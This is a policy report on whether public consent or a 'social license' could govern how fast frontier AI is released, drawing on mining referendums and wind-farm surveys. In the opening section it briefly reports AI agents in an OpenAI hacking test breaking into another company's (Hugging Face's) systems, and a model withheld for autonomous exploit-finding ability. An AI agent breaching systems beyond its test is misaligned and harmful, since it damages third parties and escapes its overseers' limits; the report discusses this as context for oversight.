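# Can Public Consent Set the Pace of Frontier AI Deployment?

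## What would it mean for the public to consent to the pace of AI?

Public consent to the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that the people AI affects should be able to agree to, or refuse, the speed at which companies deploy more capable systems. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, two American developers of the most advanced models, now decide largely for themselves when a new system is ready and who may use it. Governments attach some conditions to those decisions, but usually nobody asks the public beforehand whether the next model should come this year, later or at all.

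In the 1990s, mining companies began to speak of a "social license", meaning the informal, revocable acceptance of a project by the people it affects, in addition to its legal permits. Writers on AI have since borrowed the term, but a language model has no local community comparable to a mine's neighbors, unless everyone counts as part of it. Whether the idea applies to the speed of a technology also depends partly on what the words mean, and several of them are ambiguous.

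### Frontier AI, deployment and pace

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems that people build on them. A general-purpose model can write code, draft a contract and plan a holiday, unlike a model that only reads X-rays. The definition is meant to change over time, so a model no longer counts as frontier AI once newer models are well ahead of it.

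Legislators need a firmer definition, and California's chose one based on computation. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the state's law in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that in a single training run. The law also counts later rounds of training, so the disclosure doesn't settle which models the law covers. But it suggests that computation is a poor measure of capability, which is what matters to the people these models affect. California's Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027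 to recommend whether to change the definition.

Deployment means making a trained model available for use, as distinct from developing it. Under California law, a developer deploys a model when it gives a third party access for some purpose other than developing or evaluating it. Companies use the word more loosely and also talk of deploying a model to their own staff. Internal use falls outside the state's definition, but large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law exempts those assessments from public records requests.

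Pace is how quickly companies release more capable models and how quickly people adopt them. It can differ from the pace of development, which is how fast laboratories build better models internally. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of a model called Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. Six weeks later, the company announced in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it would not make the model generally available, largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. A small number of partner organizations got access for defensive security work, but ordinary customers did not get access to this large advance in capability. There was still a gap between development and release at the end of the year. 凤凰网 described three unreleased Anthropic models, dating from August, September and November 2026, that the company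 had included in its charts. The November model scored well above the best one on sale.

A company can also slow development on its own, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it judged the evidence itself and decided when to pause and when to resume. That summer, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. It restarted the large run on August 28 but delayed parts of the model's release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

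Outsiders can see AI releases but very little of the development behind them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a proposal for publishing more, says, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's answer to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for common limits on development, Jared Kaplan (2026) conceded that laboratories rarely share the relevant data. The nonprofit evaluator METR got unusually deep access to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it could publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers.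 Anyone asked to consent to the pace of development would therefore have to take much on trust.

### Consent and its lookalikes

Consent is agreement by people who knew beforehand what they were agreeing to and could have refused. For example, a patient has consented to a knee operation if they heard the risks, went home to think about it and then signed the form.

Acquiescence is putting up with something without having agreed to it. Commuters acquiesce when they keep taking the train after fares go up. *Why AI Needs a Social License* (Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills, 2022), a Boston Consulting Group article, gives a workplace example involving AI. The delivery company DHL installed a system that decides which pallets go on top when staff load its planes. At first it did worse than the staff, but it improved, prevented damage to pallets and let people work faster, and so gained what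 the consultants call "grudging acceptance". They count this as a success, and commercially it probably was, but the staff were accepting a system that DHL had already installed.

Approval in a poll is also different from consent. It is evidence of what someone thinks, but it doesn't authorize anything. For example, a woman might tell a telephone interviewer that she likes the idea of a bypass around her town, when she hasn't seen the route and her answer won't affect whether the road is built.

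A power is legitimate when people recognize it as justified. A footballer who is certain that a penalty was a mistake may still line up for it because he accepts the referee's right to decide, even though nobody asked him to agree to the ruling.

One person can hold several of these attitudes at once. An office worker might enjoy the AI assistant on her computer, put up with her employer's decision to install it, and believe that no software company should have so much influence over her working day. A survey that recorded only her enjoyment would make her look like a supporter.

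### Why good behavior is not enough

Much technical work on AI aims at alignment, which means getting systems to pursue the right objectives and behave safely. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that making a system safe and useful does not settle the political question of whether it needs further permission. AI systems already exercise power over people by ranking speech, filtering job applicants and sorting claims. People judge power partly by its results, but they also ask who made the rules, whether they can follow the reasons and whether they can challenge a decision. Alignment does not establish what right anyone had to choose the objectives. Abiri therefore claims that even "a perfectly benevolent AI" could face a full crisis of legitimacy.

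Abiri uses social media as an example. Platforms let far more people publish and organize, which Abiri counts as a net improvement by the usual measures of a media system. But people still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the terms of visibility and speech. Some companies responded by imitating public institutions. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that issues reasoned opinions much as a court does. Abiri thinks such a board can justify how a platform moderates speech, but not why the platform should have that power at all. Abiri proposes moving important rules for AI into institutions that people already accept as speaking for them, explaining the rules in familiar forms, and guaranteeing impartial review of contested decisions.

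Abiri argues persuasively that usefulness does not amount to authorization, but the argument establishes less about pace. Abiri reports that the platforms risked losing audiences and facing tighter regulation, but does not show that the loss of legitimacy slowed them down. The proposed remedies concern which rules a model follows and who writes them, so a country could adopt them all and still have no say in how soon the next model is released.

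Legitimacy also differs from consent, and measurements need to distinguish the two. Abiri, following the political theorist David Beetham, treats consent as one part of legitimacy, alongside conformity with rules and the justifiability of those rules. One part can exist without the others. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in China, where the bare forms of legality, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people see a policy as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. If people can see a power as rightful when they never had a chance to refuse it, then seeing it as rightful doesn't prove that they consented to it.

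### Who has asked for a social license for AI

Candelon and colleagues, the consultants who wrote about DHL, separated a company's legal right to use AI from its social right to do so. They insisted that companies cannot award themselves a social license and called for society's "explicit approval", which sounds closer to consent. But they defined the license more weakly, as a common perception that a company has the right to use AI for specific purposes in its own markets, and such a perception can form without anyone giving approval.

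They also considered only the acceptance of one firm's AI products. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-at-Scale Hinges on Gaining a ‘Social License’* used the term in the same way and gave Clearview AI as a warning. Clearview had built a facial recognition service on more than three billion images gathered from the internet without permission. When it offered the software for contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, the outcry over how it had obtained the images discouraged people from using it, but this refusal affected only a single company's product.

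By 2026 the term had spread from software to data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI models run. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came close to using it at Davos on January 20. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he warned that the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on AI if the results did not improve things such as health, education and public-sector efficiency. Permission in this sense depends on delivering benefits, and Nadella was not proposing to ask anyone for it.

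Much of the writing that followed treats the license as a way to build faster. *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, a World Economic Forum article by Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes (2026), called public legitimacy a "facilitator for scaling" and predicted that regions that respect community priorities will move fastest. *The $1TN Problem*, by Zachary Kaplan, Faddoul and colleagues (2026) at the advisory firm Teneo, presented social license as a factor in project timelines and deployment risk. Control Risks' *Why social license is now a strategic risk for data centers* reported that social license now comes first on the agenda in meetings with developers. Both firms have a business interest in developers' worry about local opposition. Their accounts are decent evidence that developers have this worry, but much weaker evidence that anyone intends to let the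 opponents decide.

Others use the word in a stronger sense. In *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2026) described a license that the people living with a project grant and can withdraw. They recommended citizens' assemblies, in which residents study a question and deliberate before making recommendations. (Chwalisz runs an organization that promotes such assemblies.) In *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business tied the anger over data centers to the concentration of frontier models in a few companies, and asked for shared safety standards, disclosure of risks before deployment and independent audits. None of those would by itself allow the public to block a release. In *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences*, Hetan Shah (2026) applied the idea of a social license to AI as a whole, recalling the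 British backlash against genetically modified food in the 1990s. That sense is the closest to the question of pace, but it has the fewest mechanisms for putting it into practice.

### Four conditions of meaningful consent

A license that is just a perception, or a lack of protest, is hard to distinguish from acquiescence. Consent to the pace of AI would have to meet four stricter conditions.

1. Those affected can be identified and asked. Agreement has to come from particular people, and a company cannot collect it from "society". IHRB notes that AI often affects people without their knowledge, which would include many who never open a chatbot.
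2. They are informed before the decision. People who learn of a choice afterwards can only adjust to it, and Verhulst and Chwalisz observe that communities increasingly expect a part in shaping projects.
3. They can refuse. A yes tells an observer very little if a no was never available.
4. Refusal changes how fast the technology is deployed, not only where. If a town turns away a data center and the developer builds it in the next county, the town has controlled its own land and left the pace of AI where it was.

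Surgeons would recognize the first three conditions from medical consent, but the fourth is specific to pace. A patient can stop an operation by refusing it, but a community that refuses one project may leave many interchangeable ones to go ahead.

Few technologies have ever met all four conditions, and nobody held a vote on the car, so the standard may seem too high. That is a fair reason to doubt that societies should always insist on consent, and governments legitimately do a great deal without it. But a decision that fails one of the conditions still shouldn't be called consent, and knowing which condition is missing usually shows what would have to change. This report uses the four conditions to assess the cases that follow, from mines and wind farms to nuclear waste and AI.

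## Where did the social license come from, and what makes a company respect it?

Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian gold company Placer Dome, usually gets credit for the phrase "social license". In 1996 a waste dam failed at one of the company's mines in the Philippines, and toxic mud ran into a river and buried a village. An American opinion poll that year ranked mining last among 24 industries, below tobacco. Cooney reportedly told World Bank officials in 1997 that the industry's problem was how to obtain a "social licence to operate". Colton, Corscadden and colleagues (2016) retell this story with some doubt in *Energy Projects, Social Licence, Public Acceptance and Regulatory Systems in Canada*. They searched the proceedings of the Quito conference where World Bank staff supposedly spread the phrase, and found neither the phrase nor Cooney's name.

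Other writers credit Henson Moore, who used the term in a paper industry magazine in October 1996. *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’* (Vanclay, 2026) shows that both attributions are wrong. Moore told Vanclay that he hadn't invented the term, and Vanclay found three earlier uses from 1996: a doctoral thesis in education by Florence Hamrick, a speech by a Shell director, and remarks by the head of National Australia Bank. All three used the term as though it were already familiar.

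A shorter phrase, "licence to operate", was in use before that. It appears 14 times in the final report of the Tomorrow's Company Inquiry, which the Royal Society of Arts ran in Britain from 1993 to 1995 to study what makes businesses last. Mark Goyder, the inquiry's director, recalled hearing the idea in 1992 from Robert Malpas, a former managing director of BP, who said it was already common in the extractive industries. Chemical companies were also using it by 1993. Vanclay could not establish who coined the full expression.

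Most of these early users were executives who worried about how a bad reputation would hurt them. In 1996 Simon de Bree, who chaired the Dutch chemical company DSM, complained that the industry's poor image made it harder to find land, obtain permits and use new technologies, all difficulties that slow a company down.

### The levels of a license

For some years the term had no settled meaning. When a new chief executive asked the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel to improve its social license, managers looked for a definition, found none and made one up. Two consultants to the mining industry, Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, later gave the idea more structure with a pyramid of four levels, which Colton and colleagues describe. At the bottom, the community withholds the license or withdraws it. Above that come acceptance, approval and, at the top, psychological identification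 with the project, which Thomson and Boutilier first called co-ownership. A different quality marks each step up:

- Legitimacy takes a project from a withheld license to acceptance. It means conforming to established norms, whether legal, social or cultural.
- Credibility takes it from acceptance to approval. People believe what the company tells them.
- Trust takes it from approval to identification. People are willing to be vulnerable to loss through what the company does.

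Suppose a firm wants to open a quarry beside a village. The villagers may accept it because the firm bought the land fairly and followed local custom. They may come to approve of it once the firm's forecasts about dust and noise prove right. If they would let the firm test their drinking water without checking the results, the firm has the highest level of social license. The level can vary between groups, so a shopkeeper may approve of the quarry while the farmer next to it wants it gone.

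Colton and colleagues note that the pyramid has had no meaningful peer review. Researchers have still built survey scales for the license, although Vanclay thinks it is only a metaphor and should not be measured. Acceptance is the level that needs the most care when judging consent, because it can easily be acquiescence.

### How refusal becomes a cost

The pyramid doesn't explain why a company with all its legal permits should care which level it is on. The best evidence on that is in *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs* (Franks, Davis and colleagues, 2014). They held 45 confidential interviews about what conflict with communities had cost, mainly with people in mining, oil and gas companies but also with lawyers, lenders and researchers. They also analyzed 50 mining conflicts, using public records and their own field experience. They chose disputes that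 had dragged on or escalated, so the cases show what a serious conflict can do, but not how often mines have one.

Conflicts tended to start with complaints to companies, governments or courts and to move on to physical protest. Opponents blockaded the project in 25 of the 50 cases, and the owners suspended or abandoned it in 15. In 21 cases, at least one person died.

A company keeps paying its bills while a blockade stops its work. Interviewees put the loss at about $10,000 a day for an early exploration camp and up to $50,000 a day once drilling was under way. At a large mine, most of the loss comes from delayed production. Several interviewees reported that a mine costing $3 billion to $5 billion to build lost roughly $20 million in net present value for each week of delay.

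Net present value is what a project's future income is worth today, minus its costs, with later money counting for less. To an investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere, $110 arriving in one year is worth $100 now. If the same $110 arrives a year late, it is worth only about $91 now. The delay costs the investor about $9, even though nothing was stolen or broken.

At $20 million a week, a one-year delay costs $1.04 billion, which is about a fifth of the construction cost of a $5 billion mine and about a third for a $3 billion one. Franks and colleagues checked the weekly figure against the published accounts of a Latin American mine, where a nine-month delay during construction in 2010 added $750 million in costs, or about $19 million a week.

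The figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary mines, though, because the interviewees were talking about world-class projects. At a 10% discount rate, postponing income by a year reduces its present value by about 9%, so postponement alone would cost $1.04 billion only if that income was worth about $11.4 billion. For a less lucrative mine to lose as much, idle crews and equipment would have to account for the rest. A small quarry would lose far less.

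Once delay is expensive, a project's owner has reason to compare the cost of waiting with the cost of changing the plan. Anglo American faced this choice at Quellaveco, a copper project in southern Peru. Highland farmers feared losing their water, farmers downstream feared for their irrigation, and the protests halted investment. A newly elected regional government then brought the parties together. The company agreed to look for water elsewhere and to restore the river's course when the mine closed. By 2014 the redesign had raised the project's estimated cost from $3.3 billion to $5 billion.

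If neither waiting nor redesigning the project makes financial sense, the owner may abandon it, or budget for the conflict and continue. At least one company in the study had put a 50% margin into its construction budget to cover delays from community conflict. Franks and colleagues worry that companies may become good at budgeting for conflict without addressing its causes.

Projects were most vulnerable during feasibility studies, when the company is still working out whether and how to build, and during construction. Those two stages were overrepresented among the conflicts that ended in suspension or abandonment. In these stages residents are feeling the effects for the first time, often along with an influx of temporary workers, and campaigners have specific decisions to organize around. Once a mine is running, its owner has already spent the capital and is earning revenue, and both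 the company and the government have more reason to defend it. Companies that faced conflict late in a project were more likely to add social programs, which compensate people for the damage but don't reduce it. So asking people before the decision, the second of the four conditions, matters for their bargaining position as well as for fairness.

### Tambogrande, Esquel and Conga

Manhattan Minerals, a small Vancouver company, planned a $270 million open-pit gold and base metal mine in Tambogrande, a farming town in northwestern Peru. According to The Northern Miner's *Residents shoot down Tambo Grande plan*, the mine could have displaced more than half of the town's roughly 16,000 people. The Washington Times reported that in February of the year before the vote, marchers burned the company's offices and wrecked model homes like those it was promising to displaced families.

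The municipality held a referendum on June 2, 2002, after the national government withdrew its sponsorship. Participedia, an online catalog of public participation, records that 27,015 of 36,937 electors took part. Of their ballots, 93.85% were against mining, 1.98% were in favor, and the rest were blank or spoiled. The government and Manhattan both said the vote had no legal force. Even so, the company said it would not go ahead without popular consent, according to a news report on the campaign site Mines and Communities.

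The project formally ended in December 2003, when the mining ministry told Manhattan that it had failed to meet financial requirements, according to *tambogrande voice*, a campaign page. The writer Charles Montgomery had reported that the company's agreement with the state required it to have net assets of more than $100 million and to operate another mine of 10,000 tonnes a day. Manhattan wrote off $59.3 million. It is hard to say how much the vote contributed to this outcome. The lopsided result can't have helped a small company raise money, but a richer one might have met the terms and waited for the anger to fade.

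The refusal of the pit beside the town has held for more than twenty years, but it did not settle the question of mining in the rest of the district. In December 2024, Peru's investment agency awarded El Algarrobo, a project in the district, to the Peruvian company Buenaventura, which says it will put water for the local communities first and mine afterwards. BNamericas' *Peru's preparations to award El Algarrobo polymetallic project* describes an underground mine, far from populated areas, on four of the ten Tambogrande concessions. In March 2025, Aquino's *Buenaventura seeks to unlock $2.7 billion Peru project with water deal* reported that the investment could reach $2.77 billion, but that it depends on an agreement with neighboring communities and even the necessary studies might be three years away. In 2026, the trade outlet ProActivo reported that a former mining minister was still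 urging the next government to move the project forward.

Residents have invoked the old vote against the new plan. A local blog post, Factor Tierra's *Why Did Tambogrande Invoke the Local Referendum 22 Years Later?* (2024), treats the referendum as covering the entire district, including the dry forest of the Locuto community. The ballot question was about mining in urban and farming areas and in land for their expansion, so a company could argue that the vote didn't cover a mine beneath a forest. Residents could reply that the voters' intent was clear.

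In a 2003 referendum, 81% of voters in Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut, rejected a gold mine. *Social license to operate*, by Glückler and Gutiérrez, recounts that the company and the government had refused to show residents the environmental impact study, which the province called "too technical" for them. The result wasn't binding, but mining activity stopped, and the province later banned open-pit mining. The mine was still blocked in February 2006, when the developers wrote down $379 million in assets and gave up projected reserves of $1.33 billion. The ban was a stronger outcome than the one in Tambogrande because it also bound any later company with a similar plan.

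In November 2011, after months of protest but no referendum, the owners of Conga, a gold and copper project in northern Peru, suspended construction at the government's request. The plan would have destroyed or transformed four mountain lagoons, two to supply the mine with water and two to hold its waste. Newmont, the American majority owner, reported capital spending of $1.455 billion on the project between 2010 and 2012, and Buenaventura, a minority partner, reported $498 million in 2012 alone. Franks and colleagues still described Conga as suspended in 2014, which is good evidence of a long halt but not of a permanent one, because the metal is still in the ground and work could resume if prices or governments change.

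Opponents can use official channels instead of blocking roads. Local authorities in southern Peru have been trying to stop a copper project called Tía María this way. In March 2026 Peru's Mining Council annulled the permission to begin mining that the ministry had granted the previous October, according to a ministry notice in Lampadia's *Cajamarca una region que se niega a aprovechar su riqueza* (2026). The dispute was still open in July, when the council had yet to vote on a request from the municipality, García Olano reported in *Tía María* (2026).

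Of the four conditions, these communities did better on refusing than on being asked. The votes in Tambogrande and Esquel were advisory, and Esquel's residents had to vote without the main document. The refusals did affect pace, but narrowly. Each held up a particular deposit, and Chubut's ban covered a single method of mining in one province. Franks and colleagues point out that the impacts may move elsewhere when a company withdraws, so these cases don't show that less gold was mined worldwide.

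### Is the license a shield for industry or a veto for its opponents?

Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, criticize the social license as the industry's own response to opposition, meant to keep the sector viable. They argue that it has drawn more attention to social issues inside mining companies but has offered neither a shared plan for development nor a way to regain the confidence of affected communities. Kemp and two colleagues later argued in *Differentiated social risk* that the industry confuses risks to people with risks to projects. If a mine threatens a village's wells, for example, a company can reduce the risk to its project by hiring the protest leaders without making the wells any safer.

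This criticism also applies to places where nothing seems wrong. Glückler and Gutiérrez list three reasons people may stay silent without agreeing: they fear the authorities, don't know what harm to expect, or depend on the company for work. For *In the shadows of social license to operate*, Ehrnström-Fuentes and Kröger (2017) did fieldwork among people living near tree plantations in Chile, where there had been open conflict, and in Uruguay, which was supposedly free of it. They concluded that a social license mostly indicates whether an activity has the state's support, since only the state can withdraw permits.

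Defenders of the idea can concede most of that. Vanclay agrees that a lack of protest doesn't show that a license exists but, like Candelon and colleagues, holds that companies can't award themselves one. IHRB's *Business and Society* goes further, saying that a license requires the consent of those affected. That is a good rule for using the word, but it doesn't stop a company from announcing that it has a license anyway. Owen and Kemp are right about what the concept was for, but Tambogrande and Esquel show that it can't always serve that purpose, since both companies had legal rights to their projects and still lost them.

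The opposite complaint is that the license gives opponents too much power. Colton and colleagues call it an additional layer of regulation, "albeit an amorphous one". No statute specifies who issues it, what it requires or when an applicant has done enough. They warn that a group able to threaten a veto can demand payments out of proportion to any harm it would suffer, and that the uncertainty discourages investment. The Energy Council of Canada funded the work, and the ten contributors did not all endorse every view in it. In Australia, some executives dismissed the idea as "politically correct nonsense" and had it removed from proposed corporate governance guidelines for the stock exchange.

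The vagueness gives a company a fair grievance if nobody can tell it what would count as consent. The charge of extortion fits the cases above less well. Tambogrande's voters turned down the whole project, whereas people who only wanted a better price would have bargained over the new houses Manhattan offered. Formal regulation also leaves gaps that residents have few other ways to fill. Colton and colleagues themselves describe Canadians trying to raise climate change at pipeline hearings, where the regulator had no mandate to consider it. Franks and colleagues suggest that cutting back official oversight can cost the industry more in the long run, because it makes conflict more likely.

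Haines, Bice and colleagues (2022) offer a more practical defense in *Countering corporate power through social control*. They studied coal seam gas exploration in New South Wales, Australia, and found some grounds for optimism that the license can put pressure on companies independently of the law. Much of the harm that businesses do is legal, so people who object to it may have no case to bring to court. When they declare that a company has no social license, they claim an authority that no statute gives them, which they can use to reject or change a project. Quellaveco is a fair example of changing one, because the farmers' opposition won a different water supply.

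This bargaining power has drawbacks. Haines and colleagues found that the struggle over gas broke bonds between neighbors as well as forming new ones. Companies and their supporters could also claim that their opponents did not represent the community, which was hard to disprove because nobody had defined the community.

### What the mechanism needs

Both complaints can be true, because they describe places where different groups hold power. In *How inter-sectoral power relations condition the meaning of the social licence*, Boutilier argues that a company under a dictatorship needs no social license, since the threat of military force makes local support unnecessary. Where business dominates, companies can in effect award the license to themselves. Activists hold a veto in practice only where civil society is strong, and companies there fail if they ignore that veto.

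Refusal therefore works only when people can obstruct a project, whether by blocking a road, contesting a permit or voting out a governor. They need enough freedom to try and enough unity to keep going for months. Obstruction must also be expensive for the company. A mining company can't move an ore body, and once it has committed billions of dollars to one place, each idle week costs it money. If it could serve its customers equally well from elsewhere, it would lose little by leaving. People can obstruct a data center under construction because it has a physical site and money committed to it, but a company can release a finished AI model without needing access to a site that they could block.

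## How is community consent measured, and why did surveys mislead wind farm developers?

A mining company that misjudges local feeling may not find out until people block the road, when each week of delay costs it money. Companies therefore have good reason to measure the social license in advance, usually with a questionnaire. Wind power shows that a favorable survey can mislead. About four in five people in the UK told pollsters they favored it, but between 2004 and 2010 developers built fewer than a quarter as many onshore wind farms as they applied for.

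### Turning the license into a score

Robert Boutilier, who helped devise the four-level pyramid, also tried to find a way to measure the license. *From metaphor to management tool* (Boutilier, Black and Thomson, 2012) reports on a questionnaire that the three researchers had been developing since 2009 and had tested in Australia, Bolivia, Mexico and the United States. *A Measure of the Social License to Operate* (Boutilier, 2017) presents a version with just 12 statements, in which people with a stake in a mine or an infrastructure project say how far they agree with each one.

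Boutilier chose the 12 statements using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding statements whose ratings rise and fall together. In an invented example, people who agree that "The company treats us fairly" will probably also agree that "We can believe what the company tells us", which suggests that both statements reflect one underlying attitude. Agreement with "The trucks are loud" may depend mostly on whether someone lives beside the road, so a researcher would drop that statement. Boutilier repeated the process with data from several countries until the remaining statements were highly consistent with one another.

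Averaging the answers gives a score, and a higher score means a stronger license. But an average can hide a divided village. On a scale from 1 to 5, a village where everyone answers 3 has the same average as one where half answer 5 and half answer 1. The first village will probably leave the company alone, while the second might blockade it.

Boutilier checked the scale against qualitative judgments of how much license projects had, and considered whether it helped companies plan how to reduce their social and political risks. Those are sensible tests for a management tool, but they don't show whether a high score reflects consent or acquiescence.

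### Why people accept a mine

In *The paths to social licence to operate*, Moffat and Zhang (2014) studied what makes people accept a mine. They surveyed residents of an Australian mining region over time and analyzed the answers with path analysis, in which researchers propose a chain of causes and estimate the strength of each link from the data.

In the model, three things affected people's acceptance of the mine through their trust in the company: the mine's harm to local services and other social infrastructure, the quality of people's contact with company staff, and whether the staff treated them fairly. For example, a resident who gets a straight answer about when the blasting will happen may come to trust the company and put up with the mine for that reason.

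Path analysis can't prove that the causes run in the proposed direction. A woman who already likes the mine, perhaps because her son works there, may remember its staff as fairer than they were. An experiment deals with this problem better. For McCrea, Walton and Measham (2018), in *Stakeholder engagement processes for mining projects*, 1,221 people in regional Australia each read a letter from a fictitious company, Nortor Mining Corporation, about a mine it wanted to open near them. The researchers assigned the letters at random:

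- The basic letter described the project and invited the reader to a community meeting.
- A second version added a forecast of 200 to 400 local jobs.
- A third left out the jobs and explained the government's rules and how residents could take part.
- A fourth contained everything.

Reading about the rules and the opportunities to take part increased people's trust in the industry and their acceptance of the mine, and made them less inclined to oppose it. Reading about jobs made the benefits seem larger and more fairly shared, but had no direct effect on acceptance. The effects were small, but participants were randomly assigned what to read, so the results are good evidence that people respond to the promise of a fair process.

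In its letter, Nortor promised a committee of five residents, two council representatives and two company representatives to encourage "constructive dialogue". Nothing in the letter gave the committee power to stop the mine. The description alone raised acceptance, so a company could improve its measured social license without letting anyone refuse.

### When a whole country answers

Most people in a big city have never dealt with a mining company, so a national survey can't usefully ask how its staff treated them. In *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*, Zhang, Moffat and colleagues surveyed 5,121 people in Australia, 5,122 in China and 1,598 in Chile about the industry as a whole. They asked whether mining's benefits were fairly shared, whether the industry dealt fairly with society, and how much confidence people had in the way it was governed.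 All three affected acceptance, both directly and through trust, but their relative importance differed between countries. Ratings on all three were fairly low in every country.

A national sample also changes whose answers count. Suppose that 2,000 people live beside a mine in a country of 20 million. A random national sample of 1,000 people will most likely include none of them. The survey could measure national opinion accurately without including anyone who hears the blasting.

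McCrea and colleagues compared their regional respondents with city dwellers who had answered an earlier survey about the same imaginary iron ore mine. The regional group viewed the mine more favorably and was less inclined to oppose it, so regional residents are not always the more hostile group.

Stuart, Bond and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptualising social licence to operate*, reviewed competing definitions of a social license and found no agreement on which groups have to accept a project, how to weigh them when they conflict, or how much consensus is enough. Each scale measures the license as its designers define it. A national sample is easier to defend for AI, which affects people everywhere, but a poll about AI in general doesn't measure acceptance of any particular release.

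### Whom each method counts

Surveys, petitions, council votes and referendums are all ways to find out what a community wants, but each counts a different set of people.

| Method | Whom it counts | Whom it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey | A sample of people in a chosen area | People who don't respond, and most of those directly affected if the area is large |
| Petition or planning consultation | People who sign or write in | Mild supporters, busy people and anyone who didn't hear about it |
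| Council vote | Elected councillors | Residents who disagree with their councillors, and neighbors across the boundary |
| Referendum | Registered voters who turn out | Children, people without a vote and those who stay at home |

Planning consultations and surveys can give opposite results. In 1994, a consultation on a proposed wind farm at Carno in central Wales drew 47 objectors and 40 supporters. A few months later, University of Wales researchers surveyed a random sample of people living near an existing wind farm a few miles away, and supporters outnumbered objectors by 74% to 23%. Bell, Gray and Haggett (2005), in *The 'Social Gap' in Wind Farm Siting Decisions*, repeat this comparison with two cautions. Opposition often falls once turbines are running, so the survey may have overstated support for a wind farm that hadn't been built. The Carno wind farm also received planning permission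 even though objectors outnumbered supporters in the consultation.

A referendum requires less effort than writing to the council, so it might bring out more of the quiet supporters. Bell and colleagues doubted that many people would vote, given the low turnout in local elections. Turnout was high in Tambogrande, where nearly three quarters of electors voted on the mine in 2002, but they had far more at stake than a view. Someone also has to decide whether to give a vote to the nearest village, the district, or everyone whom the continued use of fossil fuels would harm. The nearest households and the whole nation could easily vote in opposite ways on the same wind farm.

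### The social gap in wind power

About 80% of the UK public supported wind energy in surveys, but only a quarter of the wind capacity under contract had come into operation. Bell and colleagues named this difference the "social gap" and offered three possible explanations.

One reason surveys misled developers is that a minority of opponents dominates the planning process. Developers typically chose a site, announced it and then defended it, so the public's role was mainly to criticize. Opponents also have more reason to take part than supporters. A man who loves the ridge above his house might save it by spending a few evenings writing letters and calling on his neighbors. A neighbor who wants cleaner electricity would give up the same evenings for one wind farm's tiny effect on the climate, so she stays at home and hopes somebody else will speak up.

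Another explanation is that support is conditional. Polls that ask whether people favor wind energy usually leave no room for "yes, but not on that hill" or "yes, if it doesn't kill birds". The Campaign to Protect Rural England, a countryside charity, welcomed renewable energy in principle but insisted that it not damage the beauty and tranquillity of the countryside. If most people think the same way, they can tell a pollster that they support wind power and later object to a wind farm without changing their minds.

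The best-known explanation for local opposition is self-interest, or "not in my backyard" (NIMBY), in which people want the benefits of wind power but not the turbines near them. This is a free-rider problem, because one local wind farm adds almost nothing to the national supply but may spoil a favorite walk. If every district reasons this way, no wind farms get built, even though everyone wants wind power.

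Eight years later, Bell, Gray and colleagues (2013), in *Re-visiting the 'Social Gap'*, measured the gap again and found that its size depends on the definition. Between 2004 and 2010, UK planners approved more than half of the onshore applications they decided, but developers completed only 201 of the 854 wind farms they applied to build, or 23.5%. Some of the rest may have opened after 2010. Aitken (2010), in *Why we still don't understand the social aspects of wind power*, criticized researchers for repeatedly citing high support in polls without discussing who had commissioned them, how pollsters chose their samples or how they worded the questions. Bell and colleagues checked seven national surveys and still found that roughly 80% of people favored wind energy, with about half strongly in favor.

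They also recognized that their first paper had failed to distinguish what people think from who has the power to decide. Polls measure only what people think. Developers who took 80% support as a sign that they would get planning permission assumed that the average citizen would decide, but the decision depended on councillors, planning inspectors and whoever was determined enough to influence them.

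The researchers added a type they called the "place-protector", who opposes a wind farm because a particular place matters to her, rather than out of self-interest or a general rule about landscapes. Money is therefore less likely to win her over than it is to win over a NIMBY. The researchers found no conclusive evidence that true NIMBYs exist, and thought there were probably few of them.

The evidence on opponents' power was mixed. Van der Horst and Toke counted 37 English wind farms that councils refused between 1991 and 2006, only eight of which were approved on appeal. Developers were more likely to lose an appeal in places with longer life expectancy, higher voter turnout and more second homes, which suggests that resources help opponents. In Scotland, however, planners approved over 90% of applications, and objectors seem to have delayed projects more often than they stopped them.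 Bell and colleagues concluded that the gap probably arose because mixed coalitions of opponents, often a minority even locally, used planning rules that let well-organized people block a project.

### What the neighbors think

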